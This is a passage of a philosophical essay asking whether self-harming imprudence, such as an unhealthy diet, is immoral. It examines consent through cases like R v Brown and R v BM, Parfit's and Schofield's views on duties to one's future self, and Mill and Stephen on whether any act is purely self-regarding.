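Kurt Baier holds that morality arises from relations between people. In *The Moral Point of View* (1958), which Shouler quotes at length, he writes that "a world of Robinson Crusoes has no need for a morality". People who lived alone and could not affect each other could still work out what was good for them, but they would be reasoning from self-interest. Baier accepts that there may be moral reasons against suicide or self-deception, but he denies that these reasons amount to duties to oneself.

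Shouler objects that, on this view, it makes no difference what a castaway does. The castaway might build a shelter and light signal fires, or swim and collect shells all day, or refuse to eat and try to end his life. But Baier can say that the first life is much better than the last, and that a castaway who throws away a good life is a fool. His view only requires him to deny that the difference is a moral one.

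Shouler also quotes a more troubling example from Warner Wick, of a man who sinks through self-indulgence from folly to "utter depravity". Wick thinks calling this man merely imprudent puts an intolerable strain on language. Wick may be right, though perhaps we call the man depraved partly because we expect him to treat others badly if he gets the chance.

Finlay has a fuller explanation of why prudence does not belong in morality. He thinks "ought" always refers to some end. Ann morally ought to do, roughly, whatever best serves the good of others, while out of self-interest she ought to do whatever best gives her a life of rewarding pursuits. A friend who tells her she ought to eat better may be right about her interests without saying anything about morality. If both ends counted as moral, it would be harder to describe the choice of a woman who can either pay for her own treatment or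 send the money to famine victims. She would have moral reasons on both sides, and we would still need to distinguish the ones that concern her own good.

According to Finlay, philosophers add duties to oneself to morality largely because they fear that it would otherwise demand complete self-denial. He thinks this fear depends on the assumption that reason requires us to put morality first, and he rejects that assumption. His own version of morality is extremely demanding. He tells his readers that they are failing to act as they morally ought by reading philosophy when so many people need their help. Ann very likely fails this standard too, but only because she could be doing more for others. Finlay accepts that people may have to look after themselves to be useful.

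Hull, in *Finlay's Radical Altruism*, doubts that ordinary usage supports Finlay. Finlay says it seems incoherent that gratuitous cruelty could be morally right. Hull replies that this shows that concern for others is an essential part of morality, but not that it is the whole. He also notes that Finlay admits most people think morality lets them put their own basic needs first, but prefers the judgements of moral saints. Saints are a poor guide to what other people mean by "morality", even if they understand it better.

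### Is the dispute only about a word?

Finlay uses "moral" for reasons that concern other people, and an Aristotelian may use it for everything involved in living well. They could agree about Ann's health, her character and what would be best for her, and disagree only about what to call her fault. Rohatyn, replying to Baier in *Self-Regarding Duties Again*, says that whether to recognize obligations to oneself is a question of taxonomy. He thinks the answer depends on the purpose the classification serves in an ethical theory.

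Philosophers have not found a definition that would settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes how dozens of them tried for decades to define moral judgement without coming close to agreement. Some said that moral rules must apply to everyone in the same situation, or override all other rules, or bring guilt and reproach on those who break them. Others limited what the rules could be about. Baier proposed that they must be "for the good of everyone alike", which, read literally, includes the good of the person who follows them.

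In the dissertation *What We Owe to Ourselves*, Kanygina (2018) argues that concern for others cannot be the defining feature of morality. Chewing with your mouth open is rude only because it affects other people, but it is a matter of etiquette, not morality. Limiting morality to concern for other people's well-being would exclude etiquette, but it might also exclude some wrongful acts. In an example from Dale Dorsey, a dying man named Stan asks that a piece of costume jewellery go to his long-lost sweetheart, but his nephew sells it and gambles the money away. Many people think this was wrong, though it is doubtful whether anything can reduce Stan's well-being once he is dead. Kanygina concludes that we cannot rule out duties to oneself by definition before examining which acts are wrong and why.

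One way to tell whether a dispute is only about a word is to stop using the word and see what disagreement remains. Without the word "moral", people could still disagree about whether Ann should feel guilty, whether others have grounds to blame her or make demands of her, and how much her reasons to eat better weigh against her other reasons.

### Guilt, blame and demands

Ingram (2018), in *Deontic Moral Experience*, follows Gabriele Taylor's view that someone who feels guilty sees herself as having violated an obligation. If this is right, Ann's guilt over her failing heart would be fitting only if she had been obliged to eat better, as Kading would say she was. An Aristotelian could more easily defend shame, since Ann might be ashamed of being greedy without thinking she had broken an obligation.

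People do blame themselves for purely personal failures, but they also feel guilty about surviving an accident that killed their friends, so feeling guilty does not prove that one has done wrong. Others rarely blame people like Ann, but that does not prove that she is innocent. They may keep quiet to avoid meddling, and Kanygina adds that open blame may interfere with a person's growth and her trust in herself. Kanygina thinks that blame can be calm and private. But if Ann's colleague privately thinks only that she is being foolish and that it is a pity, he is not blaming her.

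It is harder to explain who could demand that Ann eat better. Baier says that nobody can "complain about his own neglect of duty". Defenders of duties to oneself disagree, and can say that Ann herself is entitled to demand it. But if she owes her health to nobody, no particular person seems entitled to insist on it. A utilitarian could say that anyone may insist if it would do enough good, but then its usefulness would justify the demand even if Ann did not deserve it.

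### Do moral reasons outweigh others?

Kanygina describes a wealthy man, Bob, who can give his spare money to Joe, who is homeless and hungry, or save it for his own old age. If Bob is financially secure, he may well deserve blame for keeping the money. But if his income is unstable, and he already gives a lot to charity and supports his extended family, he seems to have good enough reason to save, and blaming him would be unfair.

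Someone who thinks that moral reasons always override other reasons has to explain why Bob may save the money. She could say that morality does not require him to help Joe in these circumstances, or that his reason to provide for his old age is itself a moral reason. Finlay needs neither explanation, because he can say that Bob morally ought to give the money away and that he ought, in his own interest, to save it. Finlay thinks that no further "ought", independent of all particular ends, decides between the two.

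If moral reasons always outweigh other reasons, and Ann's health is a moral matter, she should not neglect it merely to avoid the trouble of cooking. A utilitarian would count that trouble too, since it also affects her welfare. If Finlay is right, counting her health as a moral matter would not by itself give her a stronger reason to protect it. What is most important for her depends on what she would care about if she were fully informed, and Finlay observes that most people care more about their favourite foods than about some level of health. Ann may therefore be acting against her own interests and still be doing what matters most to her.

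## Whether consent removes the wrong of injuring someone

According to C, an act is immoral only if it harms or intrudes on someone without their valid consent. So if Ann's diet is innocent because she agreed to the damage, anyone else who damages her health with her valid consent should be innocent too. This is easy to accept about the cook who prepares her meals, since he only exposes her to a risk and she can stop eating whenever she likes. But C also implies that it isn't immoral for a man to brand her, cut off her ear or keep her as a slave if she validly consents.

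### Injury for pleasure

In 1987 British police found videotapes of a group of men having sadomasochistic sex. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Laskey, Jaggard and Brown v. the United Kingdom* (1997), the men had met for this over ten years. They beat and branded each other, causing wounds that bled and left scars. They did this in private, and the man being hurt could stop it with a code word. Nobody suffered an infection or a permanent injury, or needed a doctor.

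Prosecutors charged several of the men with assault and wounding under an 1861 statute. The trial judge ruled that the victims' consent was no defence, so the men pleaded guilty and received prison sentences. Five of them appealed, and the House of Lords rejected their appeals by three votes to two in *R v Brown* (1993).

Everyone agreed that consent is a complete defence to common assault, which need not involve any injury. They disagreed about "actual bodily harm", which is a more than trifling injury that interferes with a person's health or comfort. The majority held that consent is no defence to causing such an injury, except in activities the law already accepts, such as surgery, boxing and tattooing. They relied on an earlier case about two youths who settled a quarrel with their fists, in which the court said that people should not cause each other bodily harm "for no good reason".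 The majority did not think sexual pleasure was a good reason.

Lord Templeman, in the majority, doubted the consent itself, because the men used drink and drugs to obtain it, some of the victims were young, and one man who was branded twice may not have agreed to the second branding. He also feared infection and uncontrolled violence. But he ended by saying that "pleasure derived from the infliction of pain is an evil thing". If that was his real objection, he would have reached the same decision even if everyone had consented while sober and the instruments had been sterile.

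Lord Mustill, dissenting, thought the statute was meant for a different kind of conduct. He replied that medicine had reduced the risk of infection, and that if someone was seriously injured, the ordinary law could punish whoever caused it. He gave more weight to the danger that the group would draw in young people, but other laws already dealt with that. He thought the argument about recruiting adults was circular, because persuading an adult to join an activity is no ground for making it criminal unless there is already something criminal about it. Lord Slynn, the other dissenter, would have allowed adults to consent in private to anything short of serious injury. He found it strange that two youths commit a crime if one gets a bloody nose in a private fight, while a heavyweight boxer may lawfully try to knock his opponent out.

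Three of the men then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the convictions violated their right to respect for private life. The court unanimously rejected the complaint. The Independent's *Prosecution of sado-masochists necessary in a democracy* reports that the court's ground was "the protection of health", which is much narrower than Templeman's.

### Crimes with willing victims

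Mustill told his colleagues that they were not deciding whether the men's conduct was morally right. He accepted that very many people would call it "repulsively wrong", but said this did not make it a crime under the statute. Likewise, the convictions do not show that the men did anything immoral.

Some of the older law is compatible with the view that consent separates imprudent acts from immoral ones. James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian judge, wrote that everyone has a right to consent to bodily harm "not amounting to a maim". A maim was an injury that left a man less able to fight, and the law forbade it because it cost the king a soldier without the king's consent. In an 1882 case about a prize fight, another judge, Hawkins, said that a man who consents may lose his own right to sue but cannot give away the public's interests. On this reasoning, the fighters do not wrong each other,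 though they may wrong the public.

So a crime with a willing victim refutes C only if the act would still be immoral even when it affected nobody else's interests. *R v Brown* is not a clear example, because people who think the men acted immorally often have in mind the drugs, the young recruits or the risk of spreading HIV, and C can account for all of these.

### Removing an ear

The injuries were more serious in the Court of Appeal case *R v BM* (2018). A registered tattooist and piercer in Wolverhampton had begun offering "body modification". He removed one customer's ear and another's nipple, and split a third customer's tongue to look like a reptile's, all without anaesthetic. He had no medical qualifications. The prosecution accepted that all three customers had consented.

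The piercer's lawyer argued that the law should respect the customers' autonomy and treat the procedures as an extension of tattooing and piercing. The judges replied that the procedures were surgery, performed for no medical reason by someone unqualified. Removing an ear can damage hearing and paralyse part of the face. A cosmetic surgeon would meet a patient at least twice, check for psychological problems and allow two weeks for a change of mind. The piercer's customers had none of these protections, and the judges thought that some people who ask for such procedures must be mentally ill or otherwise vulnerable. He later pleaded guilty and received a 40-month sentence, according to Kingsley Napley's *Tongue splitting, ear removal and branding* (2019).

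The judges admitted that no single principle explains why consent is a defence in boxing and tattooing but not in most other cases. They found two features that may underlie almost all the exceptions: a benefit to society and the sense that criminalising the activity would be unreasonable. But it is doubtful that boxing benefits society, and criminalising ear-piercing seems unreasonable mainly because people are used to it. Moral philosophers should therefore be cautious about treating the legal line as evidence of a moral one.

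According to the judgment, the customer could have cut off his own ear without committing any offence, but a person's autonomy "does not extend to involving another in what would otherwise be a crime". Foster, in *Tongue Splitting, Nipple Excision, And Ear Removal*, asks why the law should prosecute the operator but not the customer. There are practical reasons, since the customer has already lost an ear and a threat of prosecution might keep him away from a hospital, but they do not show that the two men differ morally. If the customer's consent was valid, C implies that neither acted immorally.

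H (an act is immoral only if it harms others) does distinguish them, because only the piercer harmed someone else. But the boxer also harms someone else, and H does not explain how the piercer would differ from him.

### Being thrown for a living

In 1991 Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, began to earn money by letting customers at discotheques throw him a short distance onto an air bed while he wore protective gear. The mayors of two towns banned the events, and local courts overturned the bans. The Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court, restored both bans on the same day in 1995, one of them in *Commune de Morsang-sur-Orge*. It held that respect for human dignity is part of public order, and that the event violated dignity by using a person with a disability as a projectile, even though he took part freely, for pay and in safety.

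In *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002), Wackenheim argued before the UN Human Rights Committee that there was no work for dwarfs in France, that dignity consists in having a job, and that the ban had taken his job away. His lawyer complained that the French courts were reviving the idea of a "moral order" and asked whether judges were now to rule on citizens' happiness. The committee did not consider his claim about private life because he had not first raised it in France. It decided only that the ban was not discriminatory, finding that it applied only to people with dwarfism because nobody else could be thrown, and that it was necessary to protect public order, including human dignity. The committee therefore did not decide whether his consent should have been enough.

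*“Dwarf Tossing”, Human Dignity and Individual Agency* interprets Wackenheim's case as a conflict between two ideas of human rights, one centred on dignity and the other on agency. Unlike the men in *R v Brown*, he suffered no injury from being thrown, but the ban set back his interests. Even if the customers acted immorally by throwing him, it is hard to say that they wronged him.

They may have wronged other people with dwarfism, who never agreed to let drunken strangers treat someone like them as a ball. France came close to this argument when it said that Wackenheim's financial interests should not prevail "to the detriment of the overall community to which the author belongs", though "community" may just mean society in general. A defender of C can accept the argument if such spectacles make life worse for others with the condition. But the Conseil d’Etat said that the event was an affront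 to dignity by its very purpose, and did not rely on any such effect.

### Selling one's freedom

Mill thought that the law should not enforce a contract by which a person sells himself as a slave. He argued that we respect a person's choices for the sake of his liberty, and that this choice gives up his liberty for good. He concluded that a principle of freedom cannot require that someone be "free not to be free". He could also have appealed to harm to others because, as Saunders points out, he believed that slavery debases the master as well as the slave.

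Saunders thinks that, for Mill, agreeing to be a slave involves a kind of contradiction, so nobody can really consent to it and the harm is non-consensual. On this view, the would-be slave does not consent to the harm, just like the walker on the unsafe bridge, but the two cases seem very different. Suppose a father sells himself to a rich man to pay for his daughter's education. He may be competent, know exactly what he is agreeing to and have turned down other ways of raising the money. His decision is not contradictory, and it meets the usual conditions for valid consent. Mill's argument may show that respect for liberty gives us no reason to enforce the contract, but not that the father never agreed to it.

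A defender of C can give a simpler explanation. People can usually withdraw consent: a boxer can retire between rounds, and the men in *R v Brown* could use a code word. A slavery contract is meant to take this power away. If the father wants to leave after five years and his owner locks him in, the owner is acting against the father's present will, which is immoral under C. But if the father remained willing until he died, C would imply that the owner did nothing immoral in owning him, which many people would find hard to believe.

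### Was the consent defective?

The easiest way to defend C is to deny that the victims in the troubling cases validly consented. Saunders suggests that when someone appears to have agreed to a terrible injury, it is often more reasonable to suspect coercion or confusion than to take the agreement at face value. He adds that if officials cannot tell whether consent is genuine, the law may have to forbid a whole class of injuries, including some to which people really did consent. This could justify the ruling in *R v BM*, but it would not show that every piercer who broke the rule acted immorally.

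C can also explain why a piercer may be to blame even if his customer turns out to be sane. He cannot assess anyone's mental health, so by doing something irreversible he takes a serious risk of maiming someone who has not validly consented. This explanation requires C to cover risks as well as actual harms, but H needs the same amendment to deal with reckless doctors.

*R v Wilson* (1996), which the European Court of Human Rights summarizes, suggests that doubts about consent matter a great deal. A man branded his initials on his wife's buttocks with a hot knife, at her suggestion. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction, partly because it thought that what the couple did in private at home was not a matter for the criminal law. Some of the men in *R v Brown* had done much the same to each other. The Wilsons' marriage may have influenced the judges, but it is hard to see why marriage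 should matter morally. If we find Mr Wilson's act odd rather than wrong, this is probably because nobody doubts that his wife wanted it.

This defence weakens C very little if there is independent evidence that the consent was defective, such as drunkenness, youth or illness. It weakens C much more if the only evidence is the injury itself. If someone says that no sane person could agree to lose an ear, and his only reason is that losing an ear is so bad, he has made C impossible to refute. He would also have to explain why Ann, who is giving up years of her life for the sake of her meals, counts as competent.

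### Rights that nobody can waive

Suppose Ann asks Ruth, a surgeon, to cut off her healthy hand so that Ann can win a bet. Psychiatrists find nothing wrong with Ann, she has thought about it for a year, and Ruth does the operation skilfully. Many people would still think Ruth should have refused. They might say that some rights are too important to waive at all, or too important to waive for trivial reasons. On the second view, Ann could agree to lose the hand if it were cancerous, or to donate a kidney, but not to lose the hand for a bet. This view resembles the English judges' test of whether there was a good reason for the injury.

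Whether there can be rights that their holders cannot waive depends partly on what rights are. According to the interest theory, rights protect people's important interests, and a right might protect an interest so important that its holder cannot waive the right. According to the will theory, which H. L. A. Hart defended, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty, so a right she cannot waive makes little sense. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt note that, of the main theories, only the interest theory allows for unwaivable rights. They are open to such rights but say their own view would be easier to defend if there were none.

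If Ruth violates a right that Ann cannot waive, C is false, because Ann's consent was valid and Ruth still acted immorally. A defender of C could reply that consent is valid only if the person can waive the right. But then we would have to know which injuries are wrong before we could say which consent is valid. H is circular in the same way when harm means a wrongful setback.

Anyone who thinks people have the same rights against themselves as against others faces a further problem. If Ann cannot release Ruth from the duty not to cut off Ann's hand for a bet, she cannot release herself either, so she would wrong herself by cutting it off. She might then also wrong herself by her diet, since a damaged heart is worse than a missing hand and the pleasure of eating may seem no better a reason than a bet. One difference is that Ann accepts only a risk when she eats, whereas the loss of the hand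 is certain and Ruth intends it. Mustill likewise distinguished agreeing to an injury from agreeing to an activity that may cause one. But Ann's diet will probably shorten her life, so the difference is partly one of degree.

She could avoid this result by saying that unwaivable rights hold only against other people. But then consent would no longer explain why self-harm is innocent, and she would have to return to Slote's claim that the self is simply special.

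### Wrong without a victim

Perhaps Ruth acts immorally even though she wrongs nobody. Ann would have no complaint, but Ruth was willing to mutilate a friend for a bet, and a decent person would not be. Legal moralists hold that an act can be wrong even if nobody has a complaint about it, and that its immorality can be a reason to make it a crime.

The best-known legal moralist is the English judge Patrick Devlin. In 1957 the Wolfenden committee recommended that Parliament legalize homosexual acts between consenting men in private. Devlin replied, in lectures and essays published as *The Enforcement of Morals* (1965), that a society depends on a shared morality and may defend it as it defends itself against treason. One of his main examples was that the law does not accept the victim's consent as a defence to murder or serious assault. He thought that if the law existed only to protect individuals,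 it would have no reason to refuse this defence, so it must also be enforcing a moral principle.

Hart answered Devlin in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963). He thought the rule about consent could well be "a piece of paternalism, designed to protect individuals against themselves". The judges in *R v BM* gave a reason of this kind when they mentioned protecting people who may be vulnerable or unwell. Hart also objected that Devlin had no evidence that a society falls apart when people depart from its sexual morality. Its morality may change instead, as it since has on homosexuality.

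Feinberg, in *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988), accepted that there may be evils about which nobody has a grievance, but denied that they normally justify punishing anyone, because the person punished does have a grievance. He took seriously an example from the American writer Irving Kristol, in which well-paid volunteers fight to the death in a stadium before a willing crowd. Feinberg thought the best case for a ban was that such shows might make people more callous and so lead to harm outside the stadium.

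These are good replies to Devlin, but they do not help C much. If Hart is right, the law on consent shows neither that injuring a willing person is immoral nor that it is innocent. Feinberg even grants that there are harmless wrongs, and denies only that the state should punish them. Someone could agree with both men about the law and still think that the crowd in the stadium behaves disgracefully.

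A defender of C has to deny this, or find someone who did not consent. She can reasonably distrust disgust, which Devlin relied on heavily and which led many people to condemn homosexuality. In *R v Brown*, Lord Lowry wrote of a "perverted and depraved sexual desire", and it is unclear what the phrase conveys beyond his distaste. Lord Mustill observed that the men felt no animosity and that their partners co-operated gladly. A man who stops as soon as he hears the code word is paying attention to what his partner wants, which cruel people usually do not do.

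The stadium case is harder to answer. Suppose the spectators are all about to die, so nothing they feel can affect anyone later. Cheering while a man bleeds to death still seems worse than foolish, even if he chose to be there. If it is immoral, C is false, though it may still be true that nobody wrongs the dying man. That weaker claim is the volenti maxim, and it cannot by itself show that Ann isn't acting immorally. But her critics would still have to identify something in how she eats that deserves blame as the cheering does, and greed is not obviously enough.

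## Whether one's future self counts as another person

Ann's critics might argue instead that she is harming the woman she will be at seventy. Ann accepts the damage to her heart while she is enjoying the food, but the older woman will have to live with it and has not agreed to it. If the older woman counts as someone else, Ann is harming another person without that person's consent, and neither the harm-to-others view (H) nor the consent view (C) would show that Ann is innocent.

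### Parfit's young smoker

The British philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), argues that great imprudence is morally wrong. He starts from the reductionist view of personal identity, which *Personal Identity and Rationality* (Parfit 1982) attributes to Locke and Hume, among others. On this view, Ann's being the same person at seventy as at thirty just consists in other facts, such as continuity of memory and character. Many people assume instead that some deep fact makes her the same person.

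These connections can weaken with time. Tomorrow Ann will have nearly all the memories, plans and tastes she has today, but at seventy she may have far fewer of them. She will still be Ann, but Parfit thinks this is as trivial as the fact that modern Austria is still Austria. He also denies that identity is what people have reason to care about. He thinks that if he divided into two people, each psychologically continuous with him, he would be neither of them, yet his relation to each would contain everything that matters.

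Suppose Parfit expects a day of pain tomorrow and another in forty years. One of his reasons for caring about the pain is his psychological connection to the future self who will feel it. That connection will be much weaker in forty years, so he concludes that it cannot be irrational to care less about the later day.

The same reasoning could apply to Ann. Suppose she is 30 and her diet gives her 2 extra points of welfare a year until she is 65, a total of 70. Heart disease then lowers her welfare by 25 points a year for six years, a total of 150, so she loses 80 points overall. But at 30 she may care, on average, 80% as much about the years before 65 as about the present, and only 30% as much about the years after. The pleasures then count for 56 points and the illness for 45, so the diet looks worthwhile to her. If her concern fades only because her psychological connections to her future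 self weaken, and it doesn't fade too steeply, Parfit would not call her irrational.

Parfit thinks we should still criticize great imprudence. Calling people imprudent is no longer adequate, because it usually means calling them fools, which is a charge of irrationality. He therefore proposes to extend morality. We could say, as utilitarians do, that Ann acts wrongly because she increases the total amount of suffering. Or we could say that people have special obligations to their future selves, as parents have to their children or doctors to their patients.

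Parfit describes a boy who starts smoking, knowing but hardly caring that it may cause him great suffering fifty years later. The boy does not identify with the old man he will become, and regards him rather as he regards his friends' aged parents. Parfit compares future selves to future generations, who have no vote and cannot defend themselves against the living. He concludes that if it is wrong to impose the risk of an early and painful death on others, it is wrong to impose it on one's future self.

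Parfit's claim that we need a moral criticism of great imprudence is open to doubt. He says that such imprudence is always sad and often tragic, and someone could agree without calling it immoral. Comparing a future self to another person also makes the wrong depend on how much a person changes. If Ann's character hardly changes in forty years, her diet would be a lesser wrong than the same diet eaten by a neighbour who becomes almost unrecognizable, even if both fall equally ill. Counting all suffering equally avoids this result, but then it no longer matters whether the older Ann resembles another person.

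Parfit's view also affects which feelings would be appropriate afterwards. He imagines a deserving winner of the Nobel Peace Prize who confesses, at ninety, that when he was twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. Parfit thinks the man may not deserve punishment now, because so little connects him to the youth who did it. By the same reasoning, Ann at seventy would have little to feel guilty about, though she might resent the young woman who ate the food.

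### The Russian's promise

Another of Parfit's examples concerns promises rather than imprudence. A young nineteenth-century Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years, and he wants the peasants to have the land. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her to regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self. In middle age he asks, and says he releases her from the promise. Parfit thinks she could plausibly believe that he cannot release her, because she made the promise to the young man, who in a sense no longer exists.

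If the older man cannot speak for the younger one, perhaps Ann at thirty cannot speak for Ann at seventy, but Parfit expects such cases to be rare. He says most of us believe that someone of sound mind can always release another person from a promise made to him. The Russian's wife has a special reason for doubt, since her husband told her that losing his ideals would be like ceasing to exist. Ann has not said this about turning seventy, and she may well expect to be the same person then, even if her heart is worse.

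### Schofield's two standpoints

Schofield argues in *On the Existence of Duties to the Self* (2015) and *Duty to Self* (2021) that Ann can wrong her later self even though they are one person. He builds on Stephen Darwall's theory that moral duties depend on the demands people can legitimately make of each other. Schofield thinks two people can make such demands because they occupy different standpoints, with interests that can conflict, and not because they are separate beings. One person also occupies different standpoints at different times. At seventy, Ann could legitimately demand that her younger self stop ruining her heart, so at thirty she has a duty to stop.

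Ann has the duty even though nobody actually makes the demand. A burglar who avoids meeting the householder still breaches a duty, because the householder could have told him to stay out. Ann cannot cancel the duty in time, because only someone at the standpoint from which the demand comes can waive it, and she will not be there for forty years. Predicting that she will forgive herself would not help. As Schaab reports, Schofield points out that you may not enter someone's house merely because you know she would have let you in if you had asked. If this is right, Singer's objection that nobody can be bound by a duty she can cancel at will does not apply.

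Schofield compares a smoker's choice to that of someone who benefits herself at a third party's expense. If Ann gained her 70 points by making her neighbour lose 150, she would clearly wrong him. But suppose she enjoyed the food more and gained 5 points a year instead of 2. She would gain 175 points by the age of 65 and lose 150 afterwards, so her diet would leave her 25 points better off over her life and would no longer be imprudent. She would still wrong her neighbour if she took 150 points from him to gain 175, so on a strict version of the comparison she would wrong her later self too. Schofield accepts that it can be wrong to impose a burden on oneself even if one is better off overall.

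The comparison leaves out that the woman of seventy has had thirty-five years of good meals, while the neighbour has had none. Parfit would say that the meals compensate her less than we tend to think, because he believes that benefits at one time of life do less to make up for burdens at another if identity is not a deep fact. Kanygina disagrees in her dissertation, arguing that people understand the episodes of their lives as parts of a single story, and that Schofield is wrong to treat a person's standpoints as independent of each other. Whether Ann at seventy remembers the meals fondly or bitterly, she will remember them as hers.

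### The medicine with side effects

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests Schofield's view with a medicine that cures a severe illness today but has moderately bad side effects in the future. Suppose Ann takes it at thirty, and it spares her 200 points of suffering over the next year but causes her 40 points after she is 65. The illness would have passed by itself, so the older Ann does not owe her life to the medicine. She suffers for a benefit that came decades earlier, and she never agreed to do so. Yet nobody thinks that the younger Ann wrongs her by taking the medicine. Ann would wrong her neighbour, however, if she cured herself by secretly giving the neighbour the side effects, even if she had no other cure.

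Muñoz raises a similar objection about having his wisdom teeth out. He will spend some unpleasant hours in the dentist's chair but avoid worse trouble later. If he cannot now consent to what he will suffer during the operation, he seems to do wrong by arranging it, and it is unclear how he could give the dentist permission. If each standpoint lasts only a moment, he cannot even consent to what will happen in thirty seconds. Muñoz adds in his *Review of Duty to Self, by Paul Schofield* that people sign year-long contracts, promise to be faithful and sell property they might have kept for their old age.

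Schofield could reply that a person's later will takes priority, since a patient who agreed to an operation in the morning can refuse it in the afternoon. But the example shows only that a later refusal overrides earlier consent. As Muñoz says, Schofield needs the much stronger claim that the earlier consent was never valid, even if the patient does not change his mind.

Kanygina (2021), in *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence*, gives the example of an operation that would cause you 100 units of pain now but spare you 600 units over the rest of your life. Having the operation seems perfectly sensible. But if the rest of your life consists of ten standpoints, only 60 of the 600 units fall on each, and the complaint from any one of them is weaker than your present complaint about the 100. If we compare the complaints one pair at a time, as she thinks Schofield must, the operation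 looks like generosity to your later selves beyond what duty requires.

Schofield answers that he has not said how much people owe to their later selves, and that they might be free to impose harms on themselves that they could not impose on others. Schaab replies that these duties would then have to be much weaker than duties to others, and that Schofield has to explain why, given how closely he compares the two. One could say that the older Ann may object only to large burdens that her younger self imposed for the sake of something trivial. This would permit the medicine and might still forbid heavy smoking, but it is less clear whether it would permit Ann's meals. Muñoz notes that Schofield's book does not settle cases such as junk food. If we must weigh Ann's whole life to decide whether the older woman has a complaint, the duty begins to look like ordinary prudence.

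### When no later self is there to complain

Kanygina also argues that the later self may have no grounds for complaint even if it exists. Bob decides at fifteen not to exercise, and at sixty he is slightly overweight and cannot go hiking with his friends. Had he exercised, he would have had a fitter man's standpoint at sixty, and the one from which he now complains would never have existed. This resembles Parfit's non-identity problem, a puzzle about how an act can wrong someone who would not have existed without it. Schofield could answer that everyone has an interest in being healthy, whichever standpoint they end up with. Kanygina replies that this interest would then explain the duty by itself, making the appeal to demands between standpoints unnecessary.

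Her objection seems weak if Bob is the one complaining, because he exists either way and would have been better off being fit. Muñoz observes that people who wish they had chosen differently do not regard the better life as someone else's. But if the complaint belongs to Bob as a single person, it seems he could also have consented as that person.

Death creates a further difficulty for a simple version of Schofield's argument. Suppose that Ann's diet killed her suddenly at 65 instead of making her ill for six years. If those years would have been worth 60 points each in good health, she would lose 360 points rather than 150. But there would be no older Ann to object, so the argument would imply that the fatal diet is innocent and the less harmful one is wrong. Baehni raises the related case of a person with an incurable disease who knows that she will die soon. She too has no distant standpoint,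 but it would be strange if she therefore owed herself nothing.

Muñoz describes two versions of Schofield's principle. If duties come only from standpoints that will actually exist, Ann has no duty to avoid the sudden death. If merely possible standpoints are enough, she has that duty, because a healthy Ann of seventy could have demanded that she stay alive. But then it seems that merely possible people could demand that we create them if they would be happy, and few philosophers outside the utilitarian tradition accept that. Schofield could count only the possible standpoints of actual people, but Muñoz asks why merely possible people should be excluded if merely possible standpoints count.

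This restriction seems less arbitrary than Muñoz suggests. Schofield says that Ann owes the duty to herself, not to a standpoint, and she already exists at thirty. But if she owes the duty to herself, she is also present at thirty to waive it.

### What H and C assume about persons

Schofield regards Ann as one person throughout her life, so H implies that her diet, which harms nobody else, is not immoral. If she nevertheless breaches a duty, H is false. Defenders of H could use Parfit's talk of successive selves to count a distant self among the "others" and agree that the young smoker acts immorally, but they would have to say how weak the connections must be before a future self counts as another person.

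C is more exposed, because it does not mention others. If nobody can validly consent at thirty to an illness at seventy, C no longer implies that Ann's diet is innocent, even though she is the only person it harms. But the same reasoning would undermine much of the consent people give each other. A boxer of twenty-five accepts the risk that his opponent's punches will damage his memory when he is sixty. If his consent does not cover that damage, his opponent harms someone who has not agreed, even in a fair fight.

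Defenders of C can avoid this by holding that people have authority over their whole lives, not only the present part. This claim about persons does not follow from the definition of consent. Parfit's view of identity gives some reason to doubt it, but the examples of the medicine and the dentist suggest that nearly everyone accepts it. Ann may still be bad at imagining being seventy and ill. If so, her consent may be defective because she does not understand what she is agreeing to, but not because someone else will suffer the consequences.

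## Whether any choice affects only the person who makes it

Even if Ann at seventy is the same person as Ann at thirty, her diet may harm other people. She has no dependants and has made no promises about her health, but she has a sister, friends, an employer and fellow taxpayers. If every serious injury to oneself also injures others, H (an act is immoral only if it harms others) does not rule out that Ann's diet is immoral. Nor does C (an act is immoral only if it harms or intrudes on someone without their valid consent), unless those other people have given valid consent. Neither view would imply that her diet is immoral, but a test for separating immoral acts from imprudent ones is of little use if it can never show that an act is merely imprudent.

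### The case against self-regarding acts

In *On Liberty*, Mill himself states, without weakening it, the objection that no choice affects only the person who makes it. Someone who wastes her property harms anyone who depended on it, and usually leaves the community a little poorer. Someone who damages her body or mind hurts the people whose happiness depended on her and becomes less able to fulfill her duties to people in general. She may also become a burden on their affection or charity. If many people did this, hardly any crime would do more to reduce the total good. Even a person who does no direct harm may set a bad example.

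All of this could apply to Ann. If she falls ill, her sister will be miserable, her employer will lose an experienced worker, and Ruth may spend her weekends nursing Ann. A nephew who comes to lunch every Sunday may pick up her eating habits.

In *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873), the judge James Fitzjames Stephen argued that every act concerns both the agent and other people. Saunders reports that Stephen called the attempt to separate self-regarding acts from the rest "altogether fallacious and unfounded", and compared it to separating acts that happen in time from acts that happen in space, when every act happens in both.

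According to Liberty Fund's *Stephen’s Critique of Mill’s Idea of Liberty* (1993), Stephen believed that fear of their neighbours' disapproval restrains people far more often than fear of the law, and that people tend towards idleness without such discipline. On this view, a colleague who thinks less of Ann for her greed is helping to maintain a pressure that society needs. But Stephen did not want anyone to monitor what she does in her kitchen. He thought that law and public opinion should respect privacy, and that using them to regulate family life was like pulling an eyelash out of a man's eye with tongs. He rejected any general principle that settles such cases in advance, and preferred to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of compulsion in each case. Sidgwick, in *Review of Fitzjames Stephen, Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*, found the book inconsistent but thought that it contained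 the right arguments against *On Liberty*.

Stephen's comparison proves less than it seems to, because every act either happens in time or does not, whereas effects on others vary in size and likelihood. Whether an act is self-regarding can also depend on the occasion. Sleeping until noon on a free Sunday affects nobody else, but an air traffic controller who does so on a working day could endanger hundreds of people. So perhaps no kind of act is always self-regarding, even though many particular acts are.

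### When self-harm breaks an obligation

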